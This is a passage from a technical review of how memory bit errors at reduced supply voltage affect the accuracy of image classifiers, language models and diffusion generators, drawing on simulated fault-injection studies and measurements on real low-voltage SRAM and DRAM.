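
The second part replaces the patching memory with unused space in the activation memory. The largest layer that fitted on the chip used 1.56 MB of the 2 MB, so the chip can keep the last 256 KB at 0.6 volts and store the correct copies there.

Without protection, most of the networks were no more accurate than random guessing at all three voltages. With Shift-and-Safe, all six recovered most of their original accuracy even at 0.51 volts, where more than half of the activations had a fault. But fetching so many correct copies slowed three of the networks severely at that voltage. At 0.52 volts the average slowdown was 1.8%, and the memory used 11% less energy than at 0.6 volts, so 0.52 volts looks like the better choice.

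*Ensuring the Accuracy of CNN Accelerators Supplied at Ultra-Low Voltage*, a shorter paper by Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero, tested four of these networks at 0.53 volts, with similar results. Shift-and-Safe preserved the original accuracy and saved 8.2% of the energy used at 0.6 volts, while Flip-and-Patch kept only about half of that accuracy.

Shift-and-Safe also depends on 16-bit activations having unused high bits. When Toca-Díaz and colleagues tried 8-bit activations, the two highest bits after the sign were both 0 in only 96.7% of them, and shifting lowered accuracy by 3.2% on average. Many current accelerators use 8-bit numbers, so the results at 0.51 and 0.52 volts may not apply to them.

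### Weights compared with activations

Three groups have compared weights and activations directly, and all three found that activations tolerate fewer errors. In the Flip-and-Patch study, Toca-Díaz and colleagues protected the weight and activation memories with an error-correcting code and put faults in only one kind at a time. At 0.54 volts, faults in the weight memory reduced accuracy by more than 20% of its original value, and faults in the activation memories reduced it by more than 40%.

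Stutz and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit numbers. They injected errors once into each image before the network read it, or once into the activations after each block of layers, assuming that the chip stores these values in its SRAM. The network had been trained with a cap on the weights of each layer, which made it more tolerant of weight errors. The table shows the network's classification error.

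| Data with bit errors | No bit errors | BER of 0.1% | BER of 0.5% | BER of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.96% | 5.39% | Not reported | 7.04% |
| Activations | 5.16% | 7.38% | 21.58% | Not reported |
| Input images | 4.96% | 10.80% | 22.80% | Not reported |

Errors in 0.5% of the activation bits did far more harm than errors in 1% of the weight bits. The input images were even more sensitive at the lower rate. A BER of 0.1% was enough to double the classification error, although it flips only about 25 of the 24,576 bits in a CIFAR-10 image, and only about three of those are the highest bit of a colour value.

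Koppula and colleagues found the same ranking for DRAM, with weights usually tolerating more errors than feature maps. They searched for the highest BER that each set of weights and each input feature map of ResNet101 could tolerate with less than 1% loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The agreement is convincing because the three tests used different number formats, error patterns and networks, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the format. Protecting the weights does not necessarily protect the activations. Stutz and colleagues found that a tighter cap on the weights reduced the error caused by weight errors from 7.04% to 6.65% at a BER of 1%, but raised the error caused by activation errors from 21.58% to 27.36% at a BER of 0.5%.

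### Sensitivity of individual layers

Koppula and colleagues started their search at a BER of 4%, the highest that ResNet101 tolerated when all its data had the same error rate. Their program then raised the rate for one set of weights or one feature map at a time, in steps of 0.5 percentage points, and stopped raising it once the network failed the accuracy test. The weights of the last layer reached 13%, about three times the rate for the network as a whole. The first layers tolerated fewer errors than the middle ones.

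The program retrained the network at every step, so these limits apply to a network that had repeatedly adapted to errors. An ordinary ResNet101 would probably tolerate much less. To save time, each test used only 10% of the validation images. If that was 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 93% extends about 1.6 percentage points either side, which is more than the permitted loss. Small differences between neighbouring layers are therefore unreliable, but a threefold difference is probably real.

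The 13% limit also seems to conflict with the lower tolerance that the same study reports for the first and last convolutional layers. The study does not resolve this, but a possible explanation is that ResNet101 ends in a fully connected layer, which does not count as convolutional.

*RAPID-DNN* contains a newer comparison of layers in five networks with 16-bit numbers. Its program injected faults into one layer at a time, flipping one bit in 1% of the layer's numbers, and measured the loss of accuracy on 512 ImageNet photographs over 50 trials. The most sensitive layers differed between the networks:

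- In AlexNet, the second convolutional layer lost 57.9 percentage points and the first lost 36.4.
- In ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, the first layer was the most sensitive, with losses of 39.3 and 31.5 points.
- In VGG16, the final classification layer came first, with a loss of 18.3 points.
- In MobileNetV2, three layers in the middle of the network lost between 17.6 and 20.4 points.

Early layers were fragile in AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, as Koppula and colleagues also found. In VGG16, however, the last layer was the most fragile, whereas the last weights of ResNet101 were the most robust. Retraining and differences between the networks may each explain some of this discrepancy. The RAPID-DNN scores average over weight and activation faults, and over fault types from single flips to bursts, so they cannot show whether a layer is sensitive because of its weights or its activations. A designer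 who wants to protect only a few layers would have to test the particular network.

Results for the sign bit also differ between studies. Toca-Díaz and colleagues left it unprotected in Shift-and-Safe because faults there were rare and had an insignificant effect on accuracy. In RAPID-DNN, flipping the sign bit in 10% of numbers reduced average accuracy from 80.4% to 46.4% when sensitive layers were not deliberately placed on safer hardware. Flipping one of the five next-highest bits instead reduced it to 54.7%.

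The way each study stores negative numbers could explain this. In Zaragoza's worked examples, the sign bit is separate from the size of the number, so flipping it turns 0.5 into −0.5 and leaves zero unchanged. In two's complement, flipping the sign bit changes any number by half the format's range. RAPID-DNN's much higher fault rate and its use of weights as well as activations may also matter.

### What weight-only tests miss

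Many studies inject errors only into weights, which is simpler and gives results that depend less on the chip. But a BER that is tolerable in weights can be far too high for a chip that keeps all its data in memory at the same low voltage. In the table from Stutz and colleagues, a BER of 0.5% looks acceptable when only weights are tested, but errors in activations at that rate raise the classification error to more than 20%.

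One solution is to lower the voltage only for the weights. Stutz and colleagues note that a chip could use separate SRAM arrays for weights, inputs and activations, though they consider this potentially undesirable for the design. Lowering the voltage only for the weights would also save less energy. In the accelerator simulated in Zaragoza, activation memories make up 4 of the 6 MB of on-chip memory, so undervolting only the weight memory would leave two thirds of the total at a safe voltage.

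Errors in weights and activations at the same time could do more damage than separate tests of each predict. Stutz and colleagues tested each type of data with the others free of errors, as did Toca-Díaz and colleagues in their comparison of the two memories. The search by Koppula and colleagues is closer to real use because it raises the error rates of weights and feature maps in the same network, but its results include the benefit of retraining.

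Results for activation errors are harder to transfer from one accelerator to another than results for weight errors. To inject errors into activations, a researcher has to assume which values the chip writes to memory, how often, and in which cells, and this varies with the chip and the network. Stutz and colleagues assumed one write after each block of layers. A chip that passes some activations straight to the next calculation would expose fewer of them to faulty cells, and one that splits a layer into several parts might store some values more than once.

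## Simulated errors in language models and image generators

An image classifier gives one answer per image, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time and reads each token back in as input, so one early mistake can change everything that follows. Image generators also work in many steps, each starting from the previous result. Researchers inject faults into these models much as they do into classifiers, but they need different measures of damage, and in language models they can also corrupt the key-value cache.

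### Perplexity

A language model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that really came next in a test text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the text, p₂ to the second, and so on up to the Nth. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a version that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A damaged model can have an even higher perplexity, because it can give wrong tokens high probabilities and the right token almost none.

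Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even on the same text. The usual text is WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On it, Llama 3 8B without bit errors scores 6.14 in tests by Xia and Zhang, 9.01 in tests by Zhang and Fong, and 5.37 or 6.64 in two tests by Mubarik and colleagues. Differences in number format and in the length of the text passages may explain this. The rise above each study's own baseline is therefore more useful than the score itself.

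Perplexity also does not measure how one wrong token can lead to others, because during the test the model reads the true preceding text instead of its own output. Many studies therefore also test models on questions, mathematics or programming.

### Errors in the key-value cache

For each token, a language model multiplies a vector of activations by three weight matrices to get three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. To find out which parts of the earlier text matter for the newest token, it multiplies that token's query q by the key k of every token so far. The softmax function then turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1, the attention scores a. The output y is the sum of all the values v, weighted by these scores:

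aₙ = softmax(q · kₙ)

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_N v_N

The model splits the vectors into parts, called heads, and computes attention separately for each. A token's key and value do not change once computed, so the model keeps them in the key-value cache and reuses them for each new token. An error in a key changes how much one earlier token counts, and an error in a value changes what that token contributes. Refreshing the memory does not correct the error, because a refresh writes the wrong bit back.

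Xia and Zhang flipped bits at random in the cache of LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. Perplexity rose by less than 0.1 from a baseline of about 5.5 at bit error rates below 0.1%, but climbed steeply above that rate.

They then tested whether the position of the errors matters. For each token, they summed the attention scores linking it to the other tokens, then split the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. At the same error rate, perplexity rose more when errors hit the high-scoring tokens, and more when they hit the upper eight bits of each 16-bit number than the lower eight.

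The same study converted longer refresh intervals into error rates and measured LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Time between refreshes | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no errors | 74.62% | 46.33% | 79.11% |
| 0.54 ms | 72.85% | 45.31% | 76.83% |
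| 1.05 ms | 70.29% | 44.19% | 76.43% |
| 2.06 ms | 66.50% | 38.52% | 74.97% |

Bit errors did not cause all of this loss, because in the lower three rows the model also used 8-bit weights and kept only 128 tokens in its cache. At 1.05 milliseconds, about 0.2% of the bits were wrong. With the same average error rate but fewer errors in the important tokens and upper bits, accuracy on ARC-Easy was 72.78% instead of 70.29%.

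Zhang and Fong found much lower limits for activations in BF16. They injected errors into the queries and attention outputs, which are short-lived activations. With all 16 bits exposed, perplexity rose quickly once the error rate passed 0.0001% (10⁻⁶). The model tolerated a rate of 25% when only the seven fraction bits were exposed. The limit for fraction bits in the key-value cache was lower, at 0.01% (10⁻⁴), because errors there persist and accumulate over a long text.

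This last limit is ten times lower than Xia and Zhang's, although it covers only the least harmful bits. Text length may explain part of the difference. Zhang and Fong based their limit on the quality of long texts. When they simulated Xia and Zhang's refresh scheme on WikiText-2, with an average error rate of 0.2%, the perplexity of five models rose by at most 0.03.

A tolerance of 0.1% still looks high for floating-point numbers. In FP16, that error rate would flip the highest exponent bit of one cached number in a thousand. Each key in a LLaMA2-7B attention head has 128 numbers, so about one key in eight would contain a wildly wrong value. A designer who stores the cache in floating point should repeat the test before relying on the 0.1% figure.

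*Not All Errors Are Equal* also tests faults in the cache itself. With one flipped bit per question, accuracy on ARC fell by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, depending on the model, less than for a flip in the weights. Keys and values were about equally sensitive, but sensitivity varied between layers and could not be predicted from their depth. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy was 82.50% with the fault in layer 8 and 73.33% with the fault in layer 9.

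### Sensitivity by bit position

Mubarik and colleagues at AMD made the widest comparison of bit positions, testing 16 models in FP16, BF16 and FP32. The models include language models, image generators, image classifiers and a speech recognizer. In the basic test, a program flips the same bit in every number in a chosen group, measures the result, then moves to the next bit.

Most of these tests corrupt values that the model has just computed, not stored weights. In models that use attention, they mainly corrupt the products of queries and keys before the softmax. They also corrupt the outputs of convolutional layers and of feed-forward blocks, the layers between attention steps. The findings therefore apply most directly to memory that holds intermediate values.

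The researchers then counted how many of the lowest bits are safe, meaning that flipping any one of them does little harm. The limits are again 1% of perplexity for language models and one point of accuracy for classifiers. For image generators, the safe region ends where moving up one bit position worsens the image by more than 5 decibels. The table gives the number of safe bits for some of the models.

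| Model | FP16 | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium (images) | 6 | 4 | Not tested |
| PixArt-α (images) | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Whisper-small (speech) | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Llama-3 8B (text) | 9 | 7 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B (text) | 10 | 7 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (classifier) | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Swin-B (classifier) | 14 | 8 | 27 |
| Lowest of all 16 models | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Fraction bits in the format | 10 | 7 | 23 |

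The language models tolerate errors in the low bits up to about the border between fraction and exponent. The classifiers tolerate errors even in some low exponent bits, while errors in the upper fraction bits harm the image generators. A chip that has to run every kind of model can therefore leave only 6 bits unprotected in FP16, 4 in BF16 and 15 in FP32.

Damage can rise sharply from one bit position to the next. In a further FP16 test, Mubarik and colleagues flipped the bit at one position in 1% of the numbers. Llama-3 8B had a perplexity of 6.64 without errors, 6.81 with flips in the lowest exponent bit, 7.01 with flips in the next bit, and 98.6 with flips in the one after that. Flipping these bits multiplies or divides a number by 2, 4 and 16 respectively, so the model tolerated fourfold errors in 1% of its values but not sixteenfold ones.

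The boundary is less sharp in other models. The accuracy of ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, fell from 80.20% to 76.26% at one position and 73.38% at a neighbouring one. BERT-base, a sentence classifier, lost at most 1.5 percentage points at the three positions tested and did best at the highest one. Differences this small may be due to chance, since the test set had only 872 sentences.

When an error flipped several neighbouring bits at once, each extra flipped bit reduced the number of safe bits by at most one, because the highest-order flipped bit causes most of the damage.

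Two other studies, using different methods, also found errors in the highest exponent bit especially damaging. Ko and colleagues showed that one flip in this bit can ruin Llama-3.2-1B, while errors in the sign and the fraction had little effect until the BER in the affected position reached 0.001% (10⁻⁵). *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that one flip in the highest exponent bit of an FP16 activation cut the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 84.00% to 62.79%. Flips in the other positions gave 80.46% to 92.89%. Some of these scores are above the model's normal accuracy, so the small differences between the other positions mean little, but the drop for the highest exponent bit is clear.

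### Bits stuck at 0 or at 1

A weak memory cell often fails in one direction only, so Mubarik and colleagues also forced bits to stay at 0 or at 1. Errors in the low fraction bits were harmless in either direction. Errors in the exponent were dangerous when they made numbers larger. Forcing the lowest FP16 exponent bit to 1 raised perplexity by 5% when it affected 0.1% of the numbers, and 30-fold when it affected 5%. Forcing the same bit to 0 did no harm at any error rate they tested.

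The sign bit showed the opposite pattern. Forcing it to 0, which makes every number positive, raised perplexity more than 1,500-fold in the worst case, while forcing it to 1 raised perplexity by less than 10%. The researchers attribute this to the values they corrupted, attention scores before the softmax, which are mostly negative or close to zero. A memory that mostly flips 1 to 0 would therefore be safer for the exponents of these values but more dangerous for their signs.

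### Errors per bit, per number and per answer

These studies report error rates in different units, so the same number can represent very different amounts of damage. The table converts one example from each study to a BER.

| Study | What the rate counts | Example | Equivalent BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Wrong bits as a share of all bits | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Mubarik and colleagues, random flips | Numbers with one flipped bit | 10⁻⁴ of all 16-bit numbers | About 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
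| Zhang and Fong | Numbers whose exposed bits the program scrambles, so that half of them flip on average | 10⁻⁶ of all numbers | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Not All Errors Are Equal* | Flipped bits per answer | One flip among 3.8 billion 16-bit weights | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In the random test by Mubarik and colleagues, a program picks numbers at a given per-word fault rate and flips one random bit in each. All 16 models stayed within 1% of their normal quality at fault rates up to 0.01%, but quality fell rapidly near 0.1%.

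Ko and colleagues report limits thousands of times lower. They injected errors into Llama-3.1-8B 100 times at each bit error rate and tested it on ARC-Easy, where random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy dropped noticeably at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, and by 10⁻⁹ it fell to the level of guessing in every trial.

Where the errors occur can explain much of this gap. Mubarik and colleagues corrupted selected values, many of which then pass through a softmax that keeps every attention score between 0 and 1. Ko and colleagues corrupted all the weights and activations at once. Their smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, has about 1 billion weights but processes 156 billion activations per trial. A BER of 10⁻⁹ therefore flips about 2,500 bits per trial, only about 16 of them in the weights.

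The amount of data also affects their comparison with image classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy did not change up to a BER of 10⁻⁹ and was close to zero in most trials at 10⁻⁷, so it tolerated a BER roughly 100 times higher than the language models did. Ko and colleagues suggest that attention and the connections that carry values past layers help a single wrong value to spread. That is plausible, but ResNet-50 also has only 25 million weights, so the same BER flips far fewer of its bits.

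### Random errors in the weights

Experiments that flip weight bits at a stated bit error rate are the closest match to running a language model from undervolted memory. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped weight bits in language models at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ (0.01%), with ten trials per setting. They tested the models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and LiveCodeBench, a set of coding tasks.

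The researchers sorted the wrong answers into four types: faulty reasoning in fluent language, a switch to another language, an answer that stops too early, and strings of meaningless tokens. In mathematics, the lowest bit error rates mostly produced faulty reasoning. Language switches and unfinished answers appeared at medium rates, and meaningless tokens became the main failure at high rates. Programming had almost no middle stage. Most wrong answers were faulty reasoning up to a BER of 10⁻⁹, and all of them were meaningless beyond it.

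Low bit error rates (BERs) may be more dangerous for users than high ones, because a fluent answer with a reasoning mistake is harder to spot than nonsense. At a BER of 10⁻⁹, only about 110 bits flip in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

Errors in the models' attention and feed-forward weights led to meaningless output at bit error rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸. The output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for each token, failed more gradually. The embedding table, which holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, was the most robust, because the model reads only the rows for tokens that occur in the text and most errors in the table therefore have no effect.

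Wen, Ma and colleagues give 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ as the typical BER of SRAM at reduced voltage, with an upper limit of 0.01%. Measured rates can be much higher, and all the rates on the three SRAM chips that Stutz and colleagues profiled in detail exceed that limit. If a model fails at a BER of 10⁻⁹, the memory that holds its weights can hardly be undervolted.

Two other studies from 2026 found that models with integer or one-bit weights can tolerate much higher bit error rates. In a third, *SANAI*, unprotected language models failed at every rate tested.

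| Study | Model | BER in the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rotated Robustness* | OPT-125M, 8-bit integers | 0.03% (3 × 10⁻⁴) | Perplexity near normal in most trials, above 100 in 5.2% |
| *SANAI* | Several models of up to 8 billion weights | 1% | Perplexity between 100 and 1,000,000, accuracy no better than guessing |
| Gao and colleagues | BinaryBERT, one-bit weights | 2 to 5% | Accuracy starts to fall |

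A bit error rate of 0.03% flips well over 100,000 bits in the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. The highest perplexity in 500 trials was 6,442.

The tests in *SANAI* start at an error rate of 1%, where unprotected models already fail, so they don't show the lowest rate that causes failure. Models with fewer than 3 billion weights reached a perplexity of 1,000,000, the highest score the test recorded.

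BinaryBERT only classifies sentences, which is easier than generating text. Gao and colleagues flipped its one-bit weights at bit error rates (BERs) of up to 10% and repeated each test five times. With 4-bit activations, accuracy began to fall at a BER above 5% and was 66% at a BER of 10%. With 8-bit activations, it began to fall above 2% and at 10% was no better than chance between two classes. At a BER of 10%, another binary model, BiT, lost 12% of its accuracy with 8-bit activations, 7% with 4-bit activations and 3.7% with one-bit activations. According to the researchers, a wrong weight changes the result more when the activation it multiplies can take a wider range of values.

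The results for OPT-125M and BinaryBERT suggest that number format strongly affects how well weights tolerate bit errors, as it does in image classifiers. However, the two models also differ in size and task, so the results do not isolate the effect of format.

Mubarik and colleagues found that sign-bit errors in the BF16 weights of Llama-3 8B raised its perplexity to about 130,000, which is what random guessing would give. The increase probably required more than one flipped sign, because in tests by Ko and colleagues, sign errors had little effect until their rate reached 0.001% (10⁻⁵), or about 10,000 flipped signs in a model with 1 billion weights.

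### When a single flip does the most harm

*Not All Errors Are Equal* tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B in FP16 on 13 tasks, with ten random faults for each question. It used LLMFI, a tool that flips one bit per answer and controls where and when the flip happens. Each fault flipped a bit either in an activation, to simulate a faulty calculation, or in a weight, to simulate a memory error.

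The study divided a model's work into three stages: processing the prompt and filling the key-value cache, generating the first token of the answer, and generating the remaining tokens. The table shows average accuracy over the three models for BoolQ and for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Task | Stage with the fault | No fault | Flip in an activation | Flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
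| BoolQ | Reading the prompt | 83.71% | 82.81% | 82.05% |
| BoolQ | First token | 83.71% | 79.47% | 83.12% |
| BoolQ | Later tokens | 83.71% | 83.71% | 83.71% |
| HumanEval | Reading the prompt | 42.43% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| HumanEval | First token | 42.43% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| HumanEval | Later tokens | 42.43% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

In BoolQ the first token is the answer, so later errors can't change the score. Weight errors do more harm than activation errors in HumanEval because a program takes many tokens to write and a wrong weight keeps affecting them all. In image classifiers the ranking was reversed, and activations tolerated fewer errors than weights. However, the classifier studies gave weights and activations the same error rate, whereas each fault here is a single bit flip.

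The later tokens also differ in importance. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth token. Faults at most positions made no difference, but at two positions they reduced accuracy by up to 10%. The researchers suggest that such tokens carry the steps of the reasoning, for example a number that the model needs later.

The effect also depends on the layer. When faults hit activations during the first token, accuracy stayed stable for faults in most of the network but fell for faults in the last three or four blocks of layers. Errors in earlier blocks pass through more calculations, which can dampen them. In Phi-3.5-mini the difference was only one or two percentage points. Within the last block, the most fragile part was the layer that shrinks a long vector to a shorter one, where one bit flip cut the accuracy of DeepSeek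 7B on BoolQ from 82.13% to 72.13%. The layer that expands the vector was the most robust.

Noise tests show much larger differences between layers. Mubarik and colleagues added the same small amount of Gaussian noise to one layer of Llama-3 8B at a time. Perplexity rose 12.5-fold for the most robust layer and more than 170,000-fold for the most fragile. These results do not contradict those from LLMFI, because noise changes every value in a layer and LLMFI changes only one.

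Phi-3.5-mini averaged 65.5% over the 13 tasks without faults, 64.0% with one flip in a weight and 61.9% with two flips in the same weight. The larger Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, lost less accuracy from weight errors. When a flip hit a weight while the model was processing the prompt, its score on ARC fell by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for Phi-3.5-mini. The test questions activated only 20 to 30% of its experts, so many faults hit weights that the model did not use.

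LLMFI also ranked the number formats by how well models recover from a flip. Integers came first, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. FP32 and BF16 have the same exponent width, so a flip in the highest exponent bit is equally harmful in both. FP32 ranked higher because a single random flip is half as likely to hit that bit among 32 bits as among 16. At an equal BER, both formats would have the same number of flips in that bit, and this advantage would disappear.

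### Image and video generators

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and apply the same network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until an image or video remains. An error in a weight therefore affects every step, while an error in an activation directly affects only the step in which it occurs.

Researchers often measure damage to a generated image by comparing it with the one the model would have made from the same starting noise without errors. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the difference in decibels, and a drop of 10 decibels means a squared error ten times as large. Mubarik and colleagues found that SD3.5-Medium kept a PSNR above 24 decibels up to a per-word fault rate of 0.01% and collapsed near 0.1%. Even at 1%, errors only in the low fraction bits left the PSNR at about 27 decibels, but errors in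 the sign and exponent lowered it to less than 10.

The comparison of bit flips with Gaussian noise of equal variance, which used 3,780 images from the same model, also covered two other smooth types of noise. Bit flips did far more damage than Gaussian noise, and the other two types fell in between. Noise in proportion to each value did about 22 decibels less damage than noise of a fixed size. Smooth noise is therefore a poor substitute for bit flips in tests of this kind of model.

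PSNR penalizes any change to an image, even one that leaves it equally good. This may partly explain why image generators look like the most sensitive models in the AMD study. In *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026) instead scored videos with the VBench benchmark, which rates a video's quality and how well it matches its description without comparing it with an error-free version.

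One study tested three video generators in BF16, each with 1 to 2 billion weights. It generated 55,000 videos for each of two fault types, flipping either two bits in one weight or one bit in one activation per video. The overall score fell by only 0.3 to 3.7%. The match between video and description declined up to 6.6 times more than visual quality, and weight faults did 2.4 to 8.6 times more damage than activation faults.

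Nearly all the loss came from the highest exponent bit. In the model Latte, faults that included this bit lowered the individual scores by 46.3% on average, while no other position caused a drop of more than 3.4%. Two random flips among 16 bits include it one time in eight. The loss also varied with the number format, and the overall score of CogVideoX fell by 3.1% in BF16, 1.8% in FP32 and 1.2% in FP16.

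The average scores do not reflect some changes that a viewer would notice. Coalson and colleagues sorted 300 of the damaged videos by hand and found a visible change, such as an added tree or a picture that dissolved into static, in 28% of those with a weight fault and 7% of those with an activation fault. Since only about 12.5% of the weight faults included the highest exponent bit, flips in other positions must have caused many of the visible changes.

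The timing of an activation fault made no clear difference in these tests. However, Wen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, found that errors in the early steps of image generators did much more damage than errors in the late ones. The early steps set the layout of the picture, and the late ones add texture. The choice of measure may explain the conflict. *DRIFT* compares each image with its error-free version, so a different layout caused by an early error counts as damage, but the image can still score well on VBench.

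*DRIFT* studies errors in arithmetic circuits at low voltage and assumes that the memory works perfectly, so its error rates do not apply to undervolted memory. But its tests flip bits in layer outputs and show what happens to a wrong value afterwards. When Wen, Xie and colleagues injected an error halfway through image generation and followed one pixel, the pixel's value jumped and then drifted back towards its normal course over the remaining steps. Small errors often disappeared by the end, while larger ones could leave a visible flaw. A wrong weight gives the model less chance to recover, because it adds a new error at every step.

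## Inference on real low-voltage memory

The accuracy figures for language models, and nearly all of those for image classifiers, come from software that flips bits according to an error model. A few teams have instead lowered the voltage of a physical memory, or shortened its access delays, and run a network on the bits read from it.

### Four small tasks on the MATIC chip

Kim and colleagues ran four tiny networks on their 65-nanometre chip. One recognizes MNIST digits, one determines whether a picture shows a face, one calculates the joint angles that bring a robot arm to a given point, and one estimates the value of a financial option. The digit network has about 3,500 weights and the robot-arm network has 64. The team chose compact networks because spare weights would have made the memory errors look less harmful.

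They tested each task with ordinary weights and with adapted weights, retrained around the chip's own map of faulty cells. The table shows the share of wrong answers for digits and faces, and the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the correct number) for the other two tasks.

| Task | 0.9 V (rated) | 0.50 V, ordinary | 0.50 V, adapted | 0.46 V, ordinary | 0.46 V, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
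| Digits (MNIST) | 9.4% | 70.7% | 13.0% | 84.0% | 15.6% |
| Face detection | 12.5% | 33.6% | 15.6% | 47.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot arm | 0.032 | 0.169 | 0.040 | 0.245 | 0.050 |
| Option pricing | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.023 | 0.094 | 0.026 |

More than a quarter of the weight cells fail at 0.50 volts. If about half of those cells already hold the value they default to when they fail, the bit error rate (BER) is roughly 14% or higher, far above the rates that ruined the accuracy of ordinary 8-bit classifiers in simulation. The ordinary networks on the chip did just as badly. At 0.46 volts, the digit network got 84% of the images wrong, compared with 90% for random guessing, and the face detector was barely better than chance.

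The adapted weights removed most of this loss, making the increase in error 18.6 times smaller on average over the four tasks and voltages from 0.46 to 0.53 volts. At 0.50 volts, however, the adapted digit network still lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy and the adapted face detector 3.1, both more than the common margin of one point. The digit network was also a weak classifier even on memory without bit errors, with an error of 9.4%, compared with 0.40% for the much larger MNIST classifier that Stutz and colleagues used in their simulations.

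Accepting errors saved little extra energy on this chip. The logic and SRAM together used 67.08 picojoules per clock cycle at 0.9 volts and 20.60 at 0.55 volts, the 3.3-fold saving that Kim and colleagues report. At room temperature, the first errors appeared only below 0.55 volts. Lowering the SRAM alone to 0.50 volts, where many cells fail, reduced the total to 19.98 picojoules, a further 3%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the method, because a chip can run so close to its first errors only if something compensates for changes in temperature. On the MATIC chip, a controller that monitors a few weak cells raised the SRAM voltage as the heat chamber cooled during a run of the robot-arm network. A chip without such control would need a safety margin above 0.53 volts.

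At the full 250 MHz, the circuits around the SRAM cells became too slow below 0.65 volts, so the team needed a much slower clock to reach the voltages at which cells flip. The results therefore cover only cell flips on a slowly clocked chip. Only the network's weights were in the failing memory.

### LeNet on real DRAM

Koppula and colleagues connected a DDR3 memory module to an FPGA board running SoftMC, a programmable memory controller. SoftMC let them send individual commands to each bank, choose the activation wait and lower the supply voltage, none of which an ordinary computer allows while a program runs. They ran LeNet, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 validation images at room temperature.

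The experiments used LeNet because delays from buffering data on the board, exchanging it with a host computer and sending instructions in batches made larger networks impractical. LeNet's weights take up only 1.65 MB in FP32. On reliable memory it classifies 67.4% of the images correctly in FP32 and 61.3% with 8-bit integers, well below the 93 to 94% that ResNet101 reaches on the same images.

The ordinary LeNet lost accuracy very quickly once the voltage or the activation wait dropped below the rated 1.35 volts and 12.5 nanoseconds. After retraining with errors, the network kept its normal accuracy at about 1.10 volts and 8 nanoseconds. Dynamic power would be about a third lower at 1.10 volts than at 1.35 volts.

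Koppula and colleagues call this the first demonstration of a network running on real approximate memory, but that is true only for DRAM, because MATIC ran on failing SRAM two years earlier.

A different module could have given quite different limits. Some of the DDR3L modules that Chang and colleagues tested had no errors even at 1.15 volts. On one of those, an ordinary LeNet would have tolerated a 0.2-volt cut without retraining, because no bits would have been wrong.

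For larger networks, the researchers worked out safe settings without running the networks on DRAM. They took the tolerable BER that their binary search found for each retrained network, then looked up which voltage and activation wait kept the BER of a module from one manufacturer below that limit. The table shows three of the eight networks, all with 8-bit weights and activations.

| Network | Tolerable BER in simulation | Voltage reduction | Reduction in activation wait |
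|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5% | 0.35 V | 6.0 ns |
| ResNet101 | 4% | 0.30 V | 5.5 ns |
| SqueezeNet1.1 | 0.5% | 0.10 V | 1.0 ns |

LeNet's measured limits fall between those of ResNet101 and SqueezeNet1.1, so the calculated values look plausible. But those values assume that the BER alone predicts accuracy, which is not always true when errors cluster. Koppula and colleagues also relied on simulation for the energy savings, calculating that these settings would cut DRAM energy by 21% on average for a processor with eight megabytes of shared cache.

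### An 8 KB SRAM at 28 nanometres

Yang and Murmann (2017), in *SRAM voltage scaling for energy-efficient convolutional neural networks*, measured an 8 KB SRAM to find how far its voltage could fall before a convolutional network performed worse. They compared networks trained normally with networks trained on data that included bit errors.

| Training | Voltage reduction | Leakage power | Power for memory accesses |
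|---|---|---|---|
| Without bit errors | 280 mV | 4.8 times lower | 2.6 times lower |
| With bit errors | 310 mV | 5.4 times lower | 2.9 times lower |

With the 310-millivolt reduction, the network kept 99% of its floating-point accuracy. The margin is relative, so a classifier with 80% accuracy in floating point could fall to 79.2%.

Training with bit errors lowered the usable voltage by only another 30 millivolts. This reduced access power from about 38% of the original to about 34%, so a network trained without bit errors could already achieve most of the saving. Both reductions are measured from the rated voltage, so they include savings from the guardband, where no errors occur. They do not show how much of the saving depends on accepting wrong bits.

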